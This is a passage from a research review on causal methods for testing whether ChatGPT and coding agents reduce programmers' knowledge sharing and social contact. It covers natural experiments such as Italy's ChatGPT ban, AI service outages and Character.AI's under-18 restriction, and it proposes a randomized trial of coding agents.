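The researchers added up code reviews, problem reports and contributions to discussions, and called the total "knowledge sharing". If ChatGPT had been replacing these exchanges, they should have increased when it became unavailable. They fell by an estimated 2.8%, which could easily be due to chance. The published figures make a rise of more than about 4% unlikely.

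In the four weeks after Italy's ChatGPT ban ended, knowledge sharing averaged 9.6% more than before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues present this as a benefit of access to ChatGPT, which may have freed developers to help each other. But Italian developers had ChatGPT in both periods, so comparing them can't show what access does. Only the comparison during the ban sets having ChatGPT against not having it, and it showed no clear effect.

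Developers could have used other tools during the ban, which did not affect GitHub Copilot (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*). Bonabi and colleagues found similar results whether or not Copilot fully supported a project's programming language, which suggests that few developers switched to it. A bigger limitation is that ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so its users may not yet have stopped asking each other questions.

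Outages are more recent and much more common, but shorter. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, lists 709 disruptions of between an hour and a day at 17 AI companies from January 2025 to October 2026, with an average length of under four hours. Wu used them to study people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new programs fell by about a third, while existing programs mostly kept trading as usual.

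Wu's results suggest that outages interrupt work with AI, but Wu didn't study human contact. A company could compare the times of outages with its message logs to see whether programmers ask each other more questions when their agents stop working.

Such a study would have to assume that outages happen at otherwise ordinary times. If heavy demand causes them, they will tend to happen on busy afternoons, when colleagues message each other more anyway. People also talk about the outage itself. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, and a company's logs would presumably also contain many messages asking whether ChatGPT was down for everyone, which researchers would need to exclude.

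If people asked no extra questions, that wouldn't be strong evidence against displacement either, because they could be waiting, as some participants did in the diary study by Oh and colleagues. Wu found that releases of new programs recovered on the third day after a disruption, which suggests that some developers had only postponed their releases.

The launch of ChatGPT has served as a natural experiment. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly. Posts there rose by 5.1% relative to other communities, which could be due to chance, but the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. An earlier study had found a 25% fall on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. AI can therefore replace questions on one site and leave them almost unchanged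 on another. Both studies covered questions posted publicly online, so they provide little evidence about questions people ask colleagues in person.

### Rollouts and age limits

When a company introduces AI agents a few teams at a time, researchers can estimate the agents' effect on human contact by comparing teams that have them with teams still waiting. This works only if the order in which teams get agents is unrelated to how contact would have changed without them. For example, a manager might give agents first to a team that is about to lose two people. Contact would then fall more in that team than in the waiting teams, even if the agents had no effect.

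*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses differences in when public GitHub projects adopted coding agents to study how the agents affected speed and software quality. It dates adoption to the first month in which an agent proposed a change to the code. The data also include monthly counts of comments and active users. Researchers could use such records to study human contact if they separated people's comments from those of agents. However, the projects chose when to adopt agents, and may have done so because volunteers were already leaving.

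Danish data partly test whether AI gives people more free time. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys about chatbots at work to official records of pay and hours. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, it ruled out effects of more than 2% on recorded hours, although employers had reorganised tasks. Any extra time with friends is therefore unlikely to have come from a much shorter working week. But the records don't show whether people spent their working hours with colleagues or with a chatbot.

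From 25 November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). Researchers who had already surveyed users could study companionship use by comparing 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. Suppose that time with friends rose from 2.0 to 2.4 hours a day among the 17-year-olds and from 2.2 to 2.4 among the 18-year-olds. The estimated effect of losing access would be 0.2 hours a day, which is the younger group's increase of 0.4 hours minus the older group's increase of 0.2.

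This assumes that both age groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because many 18-year-olds are leaving school. Teenagers can also give a false age or move to another chatbot. Some may lose support they valued. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes users who described age restrictions as taking away a way of coping. No before-and-after study of the change appears to have come out yet.

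### Encouraging people to use AI

Researchers who can't decide who uses AI can randomly choose whom to encourage, for example with a free licence or a bonus. In this *encouragement design*, they compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not people accepted it, and divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in AI use. Dillon and colleagues estimated the effect of regular Copilot use this way. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a similar analysis of customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, where access to an AI assistant was assigned at random.

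The calculation assumes that the encouragement affects contact only by changing AI use. A free licence probably meets this condition, but a training lunch doesn't, because people talk to each other over lunch. The calculation also assumes that the encouragement doesn't discourage anyone from using AI. Its result applies only to people whose AI use changed because of the encouragement, and not, for example, to a programmer who would have run agents all day anyway.

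The four-week ChatGPT trial left open whether heavier use makes people lonelier. Researchers could help answer this by encouraging a random half of AI users to use it more, with a bonus for an extra hour a day.

### A trial of coding agents

A feasible trial would recruit 120 teams of eight, or 960 people, from companies whose programmers already use chatbots but not agents. Researchers would draw lots to choose 60 teams to get agents immediately, and the other 60 would get them after six months. Nobody would have to give up a tool they already depended on, which should avoid much of the trouble METR had. Some people on the waiting teams might use agents privately, so the researchers would need to record agent use in both groups.

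The companies would agree that any change to team sizes, office attendance or output targets would apply to both groups. They would also collect message and call logs for a few months before the lottery, so the researchers could adjust for how sociable each team already was.

The trial would measure two main outcomes every week:

- how many questions each person asks colleagues, and how many they receive
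- how many different colleagues each person deals with one-to-one, including people outside the team

Logs would supply most of this, after messages to and from agents were removed. The logs would miss conversations at people's desks, so the programmers would also answer a few phone prompts a day for one week each month. Every two months, they would complete a loneliness questionnaire and report how much time they spent with friends and family. They would know whether they had agents, but this would bias a log of calls less than it would bias their answers about loneliness.

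Both main outcomes are necessary because people could ask fewer questions but still deal with as many colleagues as before, for example over longer lunches.

The researchers should decide before they start what would count against displacement. They should require that the teams with agents used them heavily, that the waiting teams mostly did not, and that the results ruled out a fall of 0.3 SD in both main outcomes, because failing to find a significant fall would not be enough.

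Suppose programmers deal with eight colleagues a week on average, with a standard deviation of four. A fall of 0.3 SD would then be just over one colleague. If the trial found no difference, and teammates' contact correlated at 0.2, the plausible range for the effect would run from about 0.8 fewer colleagues to 0.8 more. That would be good evidence that six months of working with agents had not reduced the number of colleagues these programmers dealt with by as much as one a week.

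The same trial would be less informative about loneliness. If teammates' loneliness scores correlated at 0.05, it could reliably detect a change of about 0.2 SD, or 0.15 SD after adjusting for earlier scores that correlated at 0.7 with later ones. It could still miss an effect as small as the one in the ChatGPT deactivation experiment. If severe withdrawal affected one user in a thousand, the 480 people with agents would probably include no cases.
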